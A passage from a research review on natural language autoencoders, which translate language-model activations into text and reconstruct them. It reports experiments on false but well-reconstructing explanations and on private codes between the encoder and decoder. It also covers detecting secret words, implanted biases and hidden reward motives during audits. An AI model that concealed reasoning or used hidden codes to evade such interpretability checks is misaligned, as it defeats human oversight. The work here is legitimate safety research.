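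In another run, Zhang and Turner ended each of Claude's summaries with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." F learned to repeat the sentence during the warm start, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps. A sentence that is the same for every activation gives G no information, and it takes up space in an explanation limited to 150 tokens. They then asked Claude to express a love of Carthage within the summaries themselves. After 200 steps, only 0.6 per cent of explanations mentioned Carthage. Reconstruction therefore removes irrelevant text quite effectively, but a false statement can survive if it varies with the activation, because it then gives G information about that activation.

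A quicker follow-up experiment replaced the summaries with the last 64 tokens of each passage, so F learned to imitate the text instead of describing it. After reinforcement learning, this NLA reached an FVE of 0.67, the same as a normal NLA trained for comparison. For a passage that ended partway through a sentence about a public television network and its web developers, the NLA wrote a new passage about someone looking for a web developer. So at least three very different kinds of text allow about equally good reconstruction.

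### Why false text can reconstruct well

The first of Zhang and Turner's two hypotheses is that the false explanations contained just enough truth for reconstruction. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the end of the passage correctly. Earlier work had found that the last paragraph of an explanation, which describes the final token, contributes far more to G's reconstruction than the others. An NLA trained only on these last paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67. If the final token and the general subject account for 70 per cent of the variation between activations, an explanation that gets both right and invents everything else could reach an FVE of 0.7, provided that G learns to ignore the inventions.

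The second hypothesis is that the falsehoods follow a pattern. If Claude tends to describe passages about dogs as being about cats, and recipes as repair manuals, G can learn to reverse the substitutions, just as it can reverse a shuffled dictionary. The paraphrase test wouldn't detect these substitutions, because a paraphrase or French translation of "a passage about cats" is still about cats. A real pattern could be much harder to notice. In experiments on subliminal learning, a model trained on number sequences from another model picked up that model's preference for a particular animal.

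A reconstructor from the normal run could help decide between the hypotheses. It should still be able to use a few true details, but it could not have learned substitutions specific to the false run.

It isn't clear how far these results extend to larger systems. Zhang and Turner studied one small, fairly old model and used 20,000 documents, while Anthropic had used 100,000 and reached an FVE of 0.75. They note that Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 was much more accurate, even though its FVE was only 0.61. In that case, 64 per cent of its claims about themes and 24 per cent of those about details were judged plausible. A larger model may therefore write more accurate explanations for reasons that FVE doesn't measure.

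Judging an explanation by whether it is true of the text is also an imperfect standard. Nothing in the English prompt established that the user spoke Russian, so a judge would have marked that claim as false. But the training data suggested that the claim described Claude's internal state quite well.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method, called cycle-consistent activation oracles. The loss covers only the trip from activation to text and back, so it enforces cycle consistency in only one direction. For the warm start, Chalnev used questions about activations and prediction of nearby words instead of Claude's summaries. The resulting descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates in 95.7 per cent of cases. Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the training had worked, because the descriptions were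 often wrong. For example, when the text was a word problem about Alice and some apples, one description was about Sarah giving away marbles.

Chalnev also compared the descriptions with linear probes, simple classifiers applied directly to the activations. The probes were more accurate on all six classification tasks. For arithmetic problems with two-digit answers, a probe always recovered the first digit of the answer. The descriptions included that digit about half the time and never gave the whole answer, so the activation contained information that the text left out.

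Denamganaï more directly measured the gap between identifying an activation and describing it, using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. G turned competing explanations into activations, and the explanation whose reconstruction was closest to the real activation won. The original explanation beat explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But it won only 60.2 per cent of the time against versions in which a separate model had changed a single claim, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". The test covered 35 conversations, and the 95 per cent confidence interval, from 47 to 73 per cent, includes the 50 per cent expected by chance.

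On average, changing one claim in an explanation increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation by 0.06 degrees. Lightly paraphrasing the explanation while keeping every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, and substituting an explanation of a different activation increased it by 23.86 degrees. G therefore penalised rewording a true explanation more than making one of its claims false.

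The result may make G look worse than it is. Denamganaï treats the original explanation as true, although NLA explanations contain many false claims. If the text were about patents, "trademark" and "copyright" would both be wrong, and there would be no reason to expect G to favor the original.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* describes a similar audit, which changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time. Only about 2 per cent of the changes clearly affected the reconstruction. This is a lower bound, because a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. Still, the reconstruction survived paraphrasing and collapsed when the important words were missing, which suggests that it depended on the gist. Probes also recovered specific facts from the activations much less reliably than general subjects, so F may not have had access to many of the details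 it reported.

The same work found private codes in a small artificial setting where the true facts were known. In all five runs of standard training, F and G came to rely on false wording. Training G independently reduced the share of these false claims that affected the reconstruction from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent, while true claims remained useful. Denamganaï found little sign of such a code in the wording of the released NLA. When an outside model rewrote the explanations without changing their meaning, the median shift in the reconstruction was only 2.1 per cent of the distance to another activation's explanation. But about one rewrite in 20 shifted it by more than a quarter of that distance, and a reader could not tell from the text which ones would.

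### Whose knowledge is in the explanation

Even a true explanation may not come from the activation, because F is a language model with knowledge of its own. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined this problem in two earlier methods for turning activations into text. On a standard set of factual questions, a Llama model that saw only the input text answered 64 per cent correctly. The two methods, which read the model's activations, scored 64 and 38 per cent. The test therefore couldn't show that either method had extracted anything beyond the text.

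Li and colleagues then trained a target model on facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods. Verbalisers that hadn't been trained on these facts got every answer wrong, although the target had learned them. In a later test, they trained the verbaliser, but not the target, on a similar set of facts. The two methods got between 12 and 50 per cent of the answers right, depending on the method and the question, even though the target's activations couldn't have contained the answers. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some were probably right by chance, but the verbaliser must have learned the list of answers in its own training.

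These experiments didn't include NLAs, but the same concern applies to Anthropic's auditing game. F started as a copy of the model under audit, which had been trained on documents about an invented research paper on the biases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that F's parameters therefore contained some knowledge of these documents. Given a suspicious recipe, F could have drawn on that knowledge to describe the biases, even if the activation didn't contain them. An auditor may not care, because the knowledge came from the audited model either way. But this possibility weakens the claim that the model was thinking about the biases at that moment.

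*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides evidence that NLAs can read new information from activations. It applies NLAs to models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. F described the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations, and the descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. The NLA was built for the original model, so it should have had no information about these secrets. The method was less successful at detecting emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly more generally. It beat a baseline without access to activations but not the best existing methods for comparing models.

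Reinforcement learning may not help reveal hidden behaviour even when it improves reconstruction. Denamganaï cites work by Anurin, who found that open NLAs mostly summarise the input. As training raised the FVE, the NLAs' success at revealing behaviours researchers had implanted fell or fluctuated.

### Looking for unwritten reasoning

Researchers hope NLAs can reveal reasoning that a model does without writing it down. They tested this with about 900 school math competition problems. They told Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B to answer immediately, and then they read the explanation of the last activation before each answer.

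A few explanations looked like real worked solutions. For the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), the explanation of Gemma's activation included the right formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2. Most explanations were much less coherent and included irrelevant methods and several competing numbers. The explanations gave a reasonably clear account of the mistake for only two of 763 wrong answers from Gemma.

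Reconstruction was also poor on this material. On 29 of 39 easy problems that Qwen solved, the average activation was closer to the real one than the NLA's reconstruction was. Much of this came from an error shared by all the reconstructions, and after the researchers corrected it, more than three quarters of the reconstructions were closer than the average. But Qwen's NLA still barely distinguished between versions of a problem with different numbers. A good FVE on ordinary text therefore doesn't guarantee a good one on the activations somebody wants to examine.

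The clearest explanation of a mistake came from a problem asking for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. According to the explanation, Gemma was looking for a Carmichael number, a type of composite number that passes a common test for primes, and 561 is the smallest one. When the researchers edited the explanation to describe the real problem and steered Gemma with the difference, Gemma answered correctly. But Claude Opus 4.7 could easily guess the same mistake from the problem and the wrong answer, so F could have guessed it too.

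The steering was also less convincing in a larger test. In 65 promising cases, steering with an edit to the problem's own explanation corrected 11 answers, and steering with an edit from another problem corrected 10. Any disturbance to the activation seems to have helped about as much as the right edit.

### Checks from outside the loop

Reconstruction shows that an explanation contains enough information for G to tell one activation from others and recover much of it. Evidence that the explanation's claims are true has to come from elsewhere, and the right check depends on the claim. Readers can check a claim about the input against the text. For a claim about what the target is doing with that information, Šekrst and Geld recommend intervention. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude Haiku 3.5 answers "Austin". In earlier work, Anthropic researchers suppressed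 the model's feature for Texas and substituted one for California, and the answer became "Sacramento". If the feature had not represented the state, the substitution would probably not have produced that answer.

Editing an explanation and steering with the result is a similar test, but it needs a control, as the mathematics problems show. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues included one when they gave Claude a hidden reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation and steering with the result made Claude choose odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. Šekrst and Geld accept that this connects the internal state to the choice, but add that the state could be a tendency towards one kind of output or represent the instructions, rather than being a belief about rewards.

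Probes can check whether an activation contains a particular fact if the target model stores that fact in a form they can read. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* proposes training the target model to store facts chosen in advance in such a form. In a small model trained this way, a separate probe scored a true claim above a false one 96 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent without the training. When an adversary edited explanations to include false claims while keeping the reconstruction score high, the probe still succeeded 95 per cent of the time, while the success rate of the probe for the ordinary model fell to 51 per cent, about chance. The method covers only the chosen facts and requires changing the model under study.

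Hidden motives are harder to check, because nobody knows in advance what to look for. Researchers can plant a motive and see whether an auditor finds it, as Anthropic did, but they then have to assume that the method works equally well on motives that arise in ordinary training.
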